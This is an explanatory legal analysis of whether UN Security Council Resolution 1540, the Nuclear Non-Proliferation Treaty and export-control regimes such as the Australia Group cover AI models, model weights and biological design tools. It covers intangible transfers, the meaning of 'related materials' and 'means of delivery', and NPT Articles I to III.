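# Resolution 1540, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls: do they cover AI models and biological design tools?

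## What are these rules, and what are the AI tools they might cover?

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors, meaning people or bodies that act without the lawful authority of any state. Older treaties ban or restrict the same weapons, and informal groups of supplier states agree on lists of goods that nobody should export without a licence. Together, these rules cover pathogens, uranium, nerve-agent ingredients, centrifuges, missile parts and the related technical knowledge. Their drafters wrote them before artificial intelligence (AI) models could propose new proteins or predict the effect of a change in a genome. Many such models are now free to download, and a laboratory that wants to publish one needs to know whether the old rules require it to get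 permission.

### Why the Security Council acted in 2004

The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) expresses the fear that terrorists might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that traffickers were dealing in them and in the materials for making them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had heightened the first fear. Datan's history of the negotiations, *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), also points to reports that al-Qaeda had tried to obtain such weapons, and to a remark attributed to Osama bin Laden that called obtaining them a religious duty.

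The second fear came from A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, who had run a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. In February 2004 US President George W. Bush described the network's exposure and the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) identifies the 2001 attacks and the Khan affair as the shocks behind the vote.

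Existing law dealt poorly with both dangers. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for the London institute Chatham House, argued that the treaties concentrated on states and dealt inadequately with private parties. The treaties also bound only the states that had joined: India, Israel and Pakistan stood outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea had announced its withdrawal. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already required its parties to pass laws, including criminal ones, against private offenders, and the Biological Weapons Convention required national measures to prevent anyone on a party's territory from making biological weapons. But no treaty required every state to take such measures for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons alike.

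A new treaty would have taken years. The Security Council could act faster because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which concerns threats to the peace, bind all member states. Bush asked for a resolution in September 2003, and the five permanent members spent the winter drafting it. China was the last of them to agree, and did so only after the drafters removed the word "interdict", which suggested stopping ships at sea. More than 30 states from outside the Council joined an open debate on 22 April 2004. Several objected that fifteen governments were writing general law for the whole world, which the Council had done only once before, in its 2001 counter-terrorism resolution. India asked who would "monitor the monitors". The Council adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

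Resolution 1540 put three main duties on states: to give no support to non-State actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts in national law, and to keep controls over the weapons and related materials. The Security Council's 1540 Committee monitors how states carry out these duties. Its mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Terrorists were the Council's main worry, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the definition of a non-State actor is wide enough to include ordinary companies, such as one that ships chemical weapons without the government authorisation it needs.

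### Three layers of rules

Resolution 1540 sits between the treaties and the export-control regimes, as the supplier groups are called.

| Layer | Instrument | Whom it binds | Which weapons | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | States that have joined | Nuclear | Binding promises not to spread or acquire |
| | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | States that have joined | Biological and toxin | Binding ban |
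| | Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | States that have joined | Chemical | Binding ban, with inspections |
| Council decision | Resolution 1540 | All UN member states | All three, and their means of delivery | Binding duty to pass and enforce national laws |
| Export-control regimes | Australia Group | Nobody in law; members apply it through national law | Chemical and biological | Common control lists |
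| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | As above | Nuclear | Common control lists |
| | Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | As above | Missiles, drones and other delivery systems | Common control list |
| | Wassenaar Arrangement | As above | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Common control lists |

The NPT, in force since 1970, sets different obligations for two classes of members. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, the nuclear-weapon states may not help any other member acquire nuclear weapons, and the other members may not make or acquire them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and 190 members in total, or 191 with North Korea.

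The BWC came into force in 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. It is weak on enforcement. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst called its parties' failure to agree on how to verify compliance notorious. The CWC, in force since 1997, has much stronger enforcement. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, its 193 parties declare their relevant chemical activities to the OPCW in The Hague, which then sends inspectors.

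None of the four regimes is a treaty. The most relevant to biology is the Australia Group (2025), in which 42 countries and the European Union harmonise their export controls on dual-use chemicals, biological materials, and related equipment and technology ("dual-use" items have both civilian and weapons uses). The MTCR dates from 1987 and has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. It restricts rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, and any system meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, also of 42 states, replaced COCOM, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War, in 1996 and has the broadest scope of the four. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying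 equipment and parachutes, which are fairly typical of its work.

The members of an export control regime agree on each entry in its control list, and each government then makes the entry law by writing it into its own regulations. An exporter who wants to send a listed item abroad applies to that government for a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, and each decides on licences on its own.

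Lists also tend to lag behind events. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its list of dual-use items in 1992, after an NPT party had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed nuclear equipment for a secret weapons programme. In 2004 the group added a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for a nuclear explosive. When members consider a new entry, they ask whether proliferators have sought the item, whether governments can control it, and whether control would do any good. The second question is hard to answer for software, because anyone who has it can copy it.

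The layers also depend on one another. Resolution 1540 defines the "related materials" that states must control partly by reference to the treaties, the regimes and national control lists. An item that the few dozen governments in the Australia Group agree to list may therefore affect what the resolution requires of every UN member. Pakistan objected to this in the 2004 debate, arguing that closed groups could not impose their lists on non-members.

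### Design tools and chatbots

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or generate biological structures or sequences. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) includes among its examples AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. A general chatbot, by contrast, runs on a large language model, which is trained mainly on text about every subject and answers in text.

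Suppose a chemist at a detergent company wants an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to break down grease in cold water. A chatbot can advise the chemist by explaining which natural enzymes digest fat, summarising the literature and suggesting a way to test a candidate. A design tool takes a narrower request, such as the geometry of the pocket where the protein must bind a fat molecule, or the sequence of an existing enzyme that works only when warm. It returns candidate proteins, either as strings of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain, or as the coordinates of a folded shape. The chemist can run the strings through a structure predictor to see which are likely to fold as intended, and discard the others. The rest is ordinary laboratory work. The chemist orders DNA that codes for the remaining candidates, uses bacteria to produce the proteins, and measures how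 well they clean.

So the tool produces information, which a laboratory still has to turn into a substance. Better predictions save time and money by reducing the number of trial-and-error experiments. They would also do this for someone who wanted to make a harmful protein, although in 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to cause harm.

The two kinds of system can be combined. A chatbot that can operate other software can run a design tool for a user who would not know how to. Moulange and colleagues similarly expected newer tools to be easier to use and to link up with one another, so that people with less training could carry out complicated biological work.

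Biological design tools were also much smaller than large language models, at least in figures from 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and cost about $63 million to train. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model for predicting protein structure, has 130 million parameters. Training it took four weeks on eight graphics chips, and Moulange and colleagues estimated that renting this computing would cost about $10,000. Many university groups can afford that, and the developers of design tools are often academic laboratories and start-ups, spread over many countries. A regulator used to dealing with a handful of large AI companies would find these developers much harder to track.

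### Weights, and how a model reaches a user

A model's weights are its learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's predictions fit the data. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model, and the code is of little use without the weights. The weights are stored as a file. At four bytes per parameter, RoseTTAFold's 130 million parameters take up about half a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. Unlike stealing a centrifuge, copying this file leaves the owner still in possession of the model, so the owner may never notice.

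The simplest way for a model to reach a user is by download. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Biologists have strong reasons to publish models this way, because it lets others reproduce and check their results. But developers lose control over how the model is used, since anyone with the weights can retrain it on new data or remove the developer's restrictions. Moulange and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting a single line of code.

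With remote access, the weights stay on a server that the developer or a hosting company runs. The user sends a request through a web page or an API, which lets one program query another, and receives only the result. The detergent chemist would get the candidate sequences but not the model that produced them. The operator can check who is asking, keep a record, refuse a request or close an account. Some developers also publish databases of finished predictions, such as the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, which users can consult without running anything.

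The third way a tool can spread is through theft or private copying. An intruder takes the file from a server, an employee leaves with it on a drive, or a scientist passes it to a friend in another country without asking. Whoever ends up with the file has everything a public download would have given them, and the developer may not know. Small laboratories are vulnerable to this. Moulange and colleagues observe that many developers of design tools lack the money and expertise for the cybersecurity that a large technology company can afford.

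### Three questions for any rule

To control such a model, a rule must cover the item, the transfer and the recipient.

The answers are fairly easy to find for the goods that the drafters knew, such as the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*. The item was of a kind that governments had agreed to control, because equipment for enriching uranium is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The transfer was a shipment by sea, which officials could find and stop, and the recipient was a known country. But the parts came from Malaysia, which is not one of the group's 48 participating governments and had made no commitment to apply its guidelines. Resolution 1540 addressed that gap by requiring every state to have export controls.

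The detergent chemist's design tool is harder to fit into these rules. The item could be the weights, the code, the training data or the sequences the tool produces, and a rule may cover one of these but not the others. A download does not go through customs. A remote query sends only an answer across the border, not the model, and when a model is stolen, no exporter applies for a licence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the developer cannot check who the recipients are or ask how they plan to use it. A ban based on purpose, like the one in the BWC, depends less on the exact description of the item and more on what the recipient intends to do with it. An export licence requirement works only where the answer to all three questions is yes.

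## Does Resolution 1540 reach software and model weights?

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* does not contain the words "software" or "data", and it uses "technology" twice, both times in the phrase "materials, equipment and technology". The resolution can still apply to an AI model in two ways. Paragraphs 1 and 2 cover what people do to obtain weapons or help others obtain them, whatever tools they use. Paragraph 3 covers items that states must control, and its detailed controls apply to a model only if a treaty, a supplier group or a national list already covers that model.

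All three paragraphs bind states. A developer has to obey only the national law that implements them, so a start-up in a country with no such law breaks no rule by ignoring the resolution. According to an explainer from the European Institute of Peace, binding paragraphs in Security Council resolutions generally begin with "decides" and not with "urges", "invites" or "calls upon". In Resolution 1540, the paragraphs on support, criminal law, domestic controls and existing treaties (1, 2, 3 and 5) begin with "decides", but the paragraph on control lists (6) does not.

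### Supporting and assisting

Paragraph 1 requires states to refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a ministry knows that an armed group is trying to make a toxin weapon and gives the group's biologist an account on a government-run design tool, that is support, just as money or a laboratory bench would be. This is true whether or not the tool is on any control list, because paragraph 1 does not use the term "related materials".

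Publication is a harder case, for example when a state-run institute puts the weights of a design tool online for everyone and the same armed group downloads them. Paragraph 1 is more naturally read as covering help given to a particular actor, which publication to the whole world is not. Read literally, it would cover publication too, because "any form of support" is broad and the paragraph does not require the state to know what the recipient is planning. But the literal reading would also condemn a state university whose microbiology textbook the group had bought, and it is hard to believe that the Council wanted that. A government that kept publishing new versions after learning that the group relied on them would have a weaker defence.

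Paragraph 1 is addressed to states, so a private developer cannot breach it. Paragraph 2 reaches private developers by requiring every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting any of these acts, taking part as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them. The footnote defines a non-State actor as any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, which can include a company, a private university or a student working alone. Paragraph 2 adds "in particular for terrorist purposes", and "in particular" means that the laws must also cover people with other motives, such as a smuggler motivated only by money.

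These laws must forbid people to make or possess weapons and their means of delivery. A file of model weights is neither, so paragraph 2 does not require any state to outlaw possessing one. Someone who uses the model to design a toxin for an attack is developing a weapon, or at least attempting to, so the law must cover that person. "Assist" is the only word in the paragraph that might cover the developer who supplied the model.

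How much would the developer have to know? Paragraph 2 gives no standard. The laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", and states adopt them "in accordance with their national procedures", which in practice leaves the question to each country's criminal law. Criminal law commonly distinguishes between a helper who wants the crime to happen, one who knows that it will, and one who sees a serious risk and carries on regardless (recklessness). The choice between these standards decides most of the realistic cases:

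- An engineer at a design-tool company answers a support request in which the customer explains that he wants a toxin to survive being sprayed, and fixes his failed run. The engineer knows the plan. Only a law that required the helper to share the customer's aim would let the engineer off.
- A company receives two warnings about a customer, does not look into them and leaves the account open. A law based on recklessness could reach the company. A law based on knowledge might not, unless the court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.
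- A laboratory publishes weights, aware in a general way that somebody might one day misuse them. Criminal law does not usually treat this as assistance, since the laboratory has no particular crime or criminal in mind.

Paragraph 2 sets a minimum, so a state could also punish careless publication. But a state that did not punish the laboratory for publishing would still have a good argument that it complies. Paragraph 2 therefore covers a developer who helps a known wrongdoer, and it has little bearing on the ordinary release of an open-weight model.

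### Accounting, guarding and exporting

Paragraph 3 is the longest part of the resolution and the closest to export control. It requires states to set up domestic controls to prevent the spread of the weapons, "including by establishing appropriate controls over related materials", and then lists four duties. Model weights are assumed here, for the sake of argument, to count as related materials.

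States must first have measures to account for and secure such items in production, use, storage or transport. An operator can account for uranium by weighing what enters and leaves a plant, because stolen uranium is missing afterwards. That does not work for a model, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Accounting for a model would have to mean recording who can open the file, who has opened it and where the authorised copies are.

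The next duty is physical protection. Locks and guards around a server room would satisfy the wording of this duty but would not stop an intruder who comes in over the network. The duty to "secure" the items fills some of this gap because it is not limited to physical measures, so a regulator could rely on it to require good cybersecurity from a developer.

The resolution also requires border controls and law enforcement against illicit trafficking and brokering. Customs officers do not see a download, but police can investigate one afterwards. A person who finds a buyer for stolen weights is a broker in the ordinary sense of the word.

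The last duty is to maintain export and trans-shipment controls. These must also cover transit, re-export, related funds and services, and end users, and must carry penalties for violations. The drafters evidently had freight in mind. When a user in one country downloads a file from a server in another, the file may pass through a temporary copy in a third. Calling that trans-shipment would be odd, though not absurd. The resolution does not define "export", so national law decides whether a download is one. End-user controls are practical for a tool that customers reach through an API, but nearly meaningless for an open-weight model.

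The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3, once for the criminal laws and once for each of the four duties, and it gives governments a good deal of discretion. One government might consider a login page appropriate for a listed model, while another might require a licence for every foreign user. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst noted that the resolution does not authorise the use of force, and that its effect would depend largely on whether the monitoring committee and supportive states could secure implementation. In paragraph 11, the Council stated its intention to take further decisions if necessary.

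Paragraph 3 arguably also covers unlisted models. It sets a general duty to prevent proliferation, "including" by controlling related materials, and "including" normally introduces part of a larger whole. On this reading, a state that knew of a dangerous, unlisted design tool would have to do something about it. The argument is defensible, and a government that wanted to control such a tool could use it to justify its law. It would be much harder to use against a government that did nothing, because the resolution specifies no measures for unlisted items, so nobody could identify a step the government had failed to take.

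### "Related materials", word by word

The duties in paragraph 3 depend mainly on a footnote that defines related materials. These are "materials, equipment and technology" that treaties, arrangements or national control lists cover, and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

The phrase "materials, equipment and technology" in the resolution's definition probably includes software, though a strict reader could conclude otherwise. Export-control regimes generally list software separately from "technology", which they define as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the Council's drafters knew these lists. But the same phrase appears in the preamble, in a passage about peaceful cooperation, where it is plainly a general description of useful things rather than a technical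 classification. In everyday language, technology also includes computer programs. And because the definition refers to what the arrangements cover, it would be strange if it excluded a class of items that they do cover. Weights raise a further doubt because no programmer wrote them as instructions, but they can still be "technology" in the everyday sense.

The phrase "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" matters more. "Arrangements" includes the informal supplier groups, which the preamble welcomes as "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation". The resolution does not define "relevant", but the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties obviously qualify, as do the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Only some of the Wassenaar Arrangement's entries are relevant, since many concern conventional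 arms. An item that a regime expressly exempts is hard to describe as "covered" by it, so the regimes' exemptions carry over into the resolution along with their entries. This especially affects open-weight models, because the regimes exempt technology and software that is already in the public domain.

The resolution's definition of "related materials" also includes items on "national control lists", so an item that no treaty or regime covers can still qualify if a state puts it on its own list.

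The item must also be something "which could be used" for weapons, whatever its owner intends. This excludes items that states list for unrelated reasons, such as a camera with no plausible use in a weapons programme. The definition includes use in the "design" of weapons, so a biological design tool that proposes the sequence of a toxin could qualify even if the user still had to make the toxin in a laboratory. A general chatbot might also qualify if its answers gave real help with the design. But a model that no treaty, regime or state has listed does not count as "related materials", however dangerous it is.

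### The same file in two countries

Suppose that two universities, one in country A and one in country B, each hold a copy of the weights of the detergent chemist's design tool, and that the tool could design toxins as well as enzymes. Country A has added models of this kind to its national control list, but country B's list has no such entry, and no treaty or supplier group covers the model.

In country A the file is related materials, so the government must make sure the university tracks and secures it, and must apply export controls. In country B the same file is not related materials, so none of the four duties in paragraph 3 applies. The university in B may put the weights on a public website without either government breaching that paragraph. People everywhere, including in A, can then download them, so the licence that A requires from its own university no longer keeps the model from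 anyone.

If the Australia Group adopts an entry for such models, an arrangement will cover the file, so both countries must control it, even if neither belongs to the group.

| Who has listed the model | Must country A control it as related materials? | Must country B? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No |
| Country A only | Yes | No |
| The Australia Group | Yes | Yes, even as a non-member |

The footnote's phrase "national control lists" probably means each state's own list, although the text does not say so. If it meant any state's list, A's entry would oblige B as well, and any one of the UN's 193 members could write export law for all the others by adding a line to its regulations. States that objected to closed supplier groups in 2004 are unlikely to have accepted that. Paragraph 6 also encourages states to develop their own lists, which would matter much less if one country's list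 applied to everybody.

If country A's government finds the controls a nuisance, it can delete the entry, and the file stops being related materials the same day. The duty in paragraph 3 is binding, but when only one country has listed an item, that country decides whether the duty covers it. The export-control clause requires states to "review and maintain" appropriate controls, so a deletion made purely to escape them might attract criticism, but it would be difficult to call it a breach.

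In paragraph 6, the Council recognised the "utility" of effective national control lists and called on states to develop them "when necessary". By the rule of thumb about verbs, this is a request, so the gap remains. The Council ordered states to control related materials but only encouraged them to write the lists that help determine what those materials are. It therefore matters a great deal what the existing lists say about biological software, and they contain little on it.

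Paragraph 5 also limits the resolution. No obligation in it may be interpreted so as to conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT, the CWC or the BWC. This concession is unusual because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a duty that the Charter creates normally prevails over a conflicting treaty, and here the Council disclaimed any wish to rely on that rule. If country A refuses to let a laboratory in a developing country have the design tool, and the laboratory's government claims a treaty right to share in peaceful science, A cannot answer that Resolution 1540 has overridden that right. Nor can anyone argue that the resolution extended the BWC to software, because that too would alter the parties' obligations. Access was still a concern in 2022. When the Council renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate that year, China's representative asked it to protect developing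 countries' right to the peaceful use of technologies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022).

### Could an AI system be a "means of delivery"?

If an AI system were itself a means of delivery, the lists would not matter, because the bans in paragraphs 1 and 2 apply directly to both weapons and means of delivery. The footnote defines means of delivery as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can deliver the weapons and are "specially designed for such use".

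A biological design tool does not meet this definition. It is unmanned only in the trivial sense that every computer program is. The examples of missiles and rockets suggest that the definition covers vehicles that carry something to a target, whereas a design tool outputs a sequence or a shape. A chatbot does not meet the definition either, even if it explains how to disperse a pathogen.

Robotic systems are better candidates for means of delivery. A drone built to spray a pathogen over a town, using a trained model to navigate there, is unmanned, capable of delivering a biological weapon and specially designed to do so. In *New technologies and AI*, an essay from the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa on the future of the resolution, Punzi (2024) argues that AI systems can count as means of delivery if they are autonomous and designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This is right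 about the drone, but the definition doesn't require autonomy, and a drone that a person steers by radio is also unmanned. Also, only the whole vehicle qualifies, because the navigation model alone can't deliver a weapon. The model could still count as related materials if a control list covered it, because that definition includes technology for designing or using means of delivery.

The words "specially designed" exclude many things that could deliver a weapon. A farmer's crop-spraying drone could spread a biological agent, but its manufacturer designed it for pesticide, so the unmodified drone is not a means of delivery. Whether a terrorist's modifications would make it one is debatable. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)* (2016) records that Kim Won-soo, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, suggested at the 2016 debate on the resolution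 that the 1540 Committee hold an open meeting on emerging technologies that people could adapt as means of delivery. Venezuela's delegate warned in the same debate that drones could disperse chemical or biological agents. Both were worried about people converting ordinary technology, and the definition is weakest there. Paragraph 2 still applies to the person who loads the drone, because the pathogen in the tank is a biological weapon and the paragraph requires laws against acquiring or using it.

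### Does the resolution exclude dual-use technology?

Punzi also argues, more broadly, that dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" from the resolution because all its provisions refer to applications whose specific purpose is to advance the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. On this reading, a generative AI model would fall outside the resolution because it has many harmless uses. Punzi calls this an important gap.

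The definition of related materials contradicts the claim as she states it. An item qualifies if it "could be used" for weapons, and most such items have peaceful uses too. The fermenters in a vaccine factory, for example, could grow a pathogen. If dual-use goods were outside the resolution, paragraph 3 would regulate very little, and the reference to the supplier groups, whose lists consist largely of such goods, would make no sense. The preamble also counts against the claim. It affirms that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in materials, equipment and technology, and that peaceful aims should not be a cover for proliferation. Those two concerns would not need balancing if peaceful and military items were distinct.

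Punzi's reading fits some of the text. The words "specially designed" make the definition of means of delivery depend on specific purpose, as she says. Paragraphs 1 and 2 are about weapons, so they cover a dual-use tool only when somebody uses or supplies it in connection with a weapon. An unlisted dual-use technology also falls outside the specific duties in paragraph 3. Many AI models are very likely in this position, but because they are unlisted, not because they are dual-use.

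The difference affects the remedy. Punzi wants the Council to broaden the resolution so that it expressly covers AI's impact on the development, distribution and proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines on how to implement the change, but she does not propose wording. If a new sentence only named AI as a concern, country B could still let its university publish the weights. To prevent that, the sentence would also have to require B to control models that no list covers.

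Some of what she would include is also far from the resolution's subject. Besides AI that makes existing weapons easier to build, she discusses generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction in its own right, through deception and political manipulation, and cites a consultancy's ranking of the top risks of 2023. The duties in Resolution 1540 concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so covering propaganda, however damaging, would require a different resolution from the Council. The case for acting on AI and biological weapons does not depend on including propaganda.

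### Intangible transfers in the later resolutions

The Security Council has returned to the subject several times since 2004, and some of its later wording fits software much better. Resolution 1810 (2008), printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends ‘1540 Committee’ for Three Years to Halt Proliferation* (2008), still contained nothing about intangible transfers, meaning transfers without a physical shipment. In the preamble to Resolution 1887 (2009), on nuclear weapons, the Council recognised the need to keep "nuclear material or technical assistance" from terrorists; the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. Assistance can be a conversation or an email, so this wording went beyond goods, but only in the nuclear field.

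In 2011, Resolution 1977 introduced the wording that matters for AI models. Its preamble, as given in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 1540 Committee for 10 Years* (2011), emphasises that states need to control access to "intangible transfers of technology" and to any information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction. The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663 (2022)*, which set the Committee's present mandate, has the same wording.

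This wording is broader than the 2004 footnote in two ways. It expressly includes transfers without a shipment, such as downloads. It also refers to information that "could be used" for weapons, even if no treaty, arrangement or list covers it. A design tool's weights are information, and so are the sequences it produces and perhaps its training data. If the Council had put these words in a numbered paragraph beginning "decides", the university in country B would need to keep its weights off the public website, or at least B's government would have to consider whether the weights could be used for a weapon.

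The numbered paragraphs on science are much weaker. These are paragraphs 7 and 8 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2325 (2016)* and paragraphs 14 and 15 of *Resolution 2663 (2022)*. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, described the 2016 text as an appeal to states to consider developments in science, technology and international trade that non-State actors could use. The 2022 paragraphs likewise only call for attention to scientific advances. A government could comply with them by discussing AI at an interagency meeting, even if it then took no action.

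The speeches about these texts were more urgent than the texts themselves. In 2016 Jan Eliasson, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, told the Council that scientific advances had lowered the barriers to producing biological weapons, and Brian Finlay, the president of the Stimson Center, listed access to illicit intangible transfers among the changes since 2004. In 2022 India's representative said that new and emerging technologies were giving non-State actors greater access to weapons, and welcomed the new mandate's attention to them. Ireland and Norway made similar points about the pace of science.

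Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, lists how to refer to new and emerging technologies among the contentious issues in a parallel review of Resolution 1540 in *Non-Proliferation* (2022), its account of that year's negotiations. Members needed more than two months of intense negotiation to settle the review's final report, whose recommendations were fairly general. Much of Resolution 2663 repeats language from the resolutions of 2011 and 2016. Council members agree more easily to wording they have accepted before, which may be the main reason the sentence on intangible transfers survived unchanged.

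### What a preamble is worth

A preamble sets out the Council's reasons and concerns, and the numbered paragraphs contain what the Council decides or requests. Lawyers use the preamble to interpret the numbered paragraphs and do not usually treat it as creating duties of its own. This division is not strict, because the International Court of Justice held in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal effect. Olvera Amado's *Binding or Not?* describes this test as still controversial, partly because its criteria are unclear, and proposes a systematic reading based on language, the provisions invoked and subsequent practice.

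The wording of the sentence about intangible transfers is weak support for a binding duty. "Emphasizing the need for States to take all appropriate national measures" is not a command, and the sentence defers to each state's own authorities and legislation. The Council invoked Chapter VII in both 2011 and 2022, which favours binding force, but in Resolution 1977 the invocation comes after the preamble, where this sentence appears, and introduces the numbered paragraphs. The most promising argument for a binding duty is state practice. If most states came to license electronic transfers and said they did so because of Resolution 1540, it would be easier to maintain that the duty to control exports had always covered such transfers.

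Diplomats behave as if it matters whether text appears in the preamble or in a numbered paragraph. In 2022 Mexico, which was drafting Resolution 2663, proposed a numbered paragraph urging the 1540 Committee to consider the full participation of women in its work. Russia objected. Mexico changed "urging" to "encouraging", and Russia responded with a competing draft. Russia withdrew that draft only when Mexico moved the paragraph into the preamble, according to Security Council Report. The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously.

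For model weights, the preamble is most useful for interpreting the 2004 export-control clause. The Council mentioned intangible transfers in the same sentence as stronger export controls, which supports the view that emailing a controlled file is an export like any other. This reading fits better with the requirement that controls be "effective", although naming the two separately could also suggest that the Council thought of them as different things. It helps in country A, where the weights are on the control list and the only doubt is whether a download counts as an export. Country B's government could cite the same sentence as a good reason to start licensing its university's model, but it would not be obliged to do so.

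## What does the NPT cover, and where does it stop?

The NPT concerns only nuclear weapons, so it places no duty on anyone regarding biological design tools. The detergent chemist's university could publish a model that designs toxins without any party breaching the treaty. The NPT may matter for AI that helps with nuclear work, such as a language model trained on uranium enrichment engineering or a program that predicts a warhead's performance.

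A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is usually the hardest part of building the weapon. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. The drafters therefore focused the treaty on nuclear materials and plants, and only a few of its words apply to a computer file.

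### Who may not help whom

Article I, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ban covers transfers to allies, other nuclear-weapon states and terrorist groups. It does not apply to a model that helps to design a weapon, because the model is not itself a weapon. Software that let the recipient launch or detonate a weapon might count as control over one, but developers would not publish anything close to that.

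The nuclear-weapon states also promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. "In any way" is broad enough to cover software. If a nuclear-weapon state's government laboratory sent a model trained on warhead designs to the defence ministry of a non-nuclear-weapon state, to help it build a bomb, the laboratory's government would breach Article I.

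This promise covers only help given to non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its arsenal, and Article I forbids helping it to make weapons. Article I does not forbid the United States to share design software with the United Kingdom, because the United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state.

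Article II binds all the other parties. They may not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. The article does not prohibit them from giving such assistance.

| Who gives software or advice for making a weapon | Who receives it | Does Article I or II forbid the giver to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state, in or outside the treaty | Yes, under Article I |
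| Nuclear-weapon state | Another nuclear-weapon state | No |
| Nuclear-weapon state | Private group | Not expressly |
| Non-nuclear-weapon party | Another non-nuclear-weapon party | Not expressly, though the recipient breaches Article II |
| Non-nuclear-weapon party | State outside the treaty | Not expressly |

Resolution 1540's ban on support closed the gap for private groups.

The NPT does not expressly ban non-nuclear-weapon states from helping others build nuclear weapons, but general international law partly fills this gap. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another break an obligation binding on both shares the responsibility. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon parties from making nuclear weapons, so if one builds a bomb with design software that another knowingly supplied for that purpose, both have done wrong.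 The rule does not apply when the recipient never joined the treaty, because that state breaks no NPT obligation by making weapons. A lawyer could still argue that such help defeats the treaty's purpose, but the drafters banned assistance only by nuclear-weapon states, which looks deliberate.

### Exports of material and equipment, but not of knowledge

Article III.2 restricts what every party, with or without nuclear weapons, may supply to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes. It covers source or special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) and "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. A party may supply either only if the nuclear material concerned is subject to safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection.

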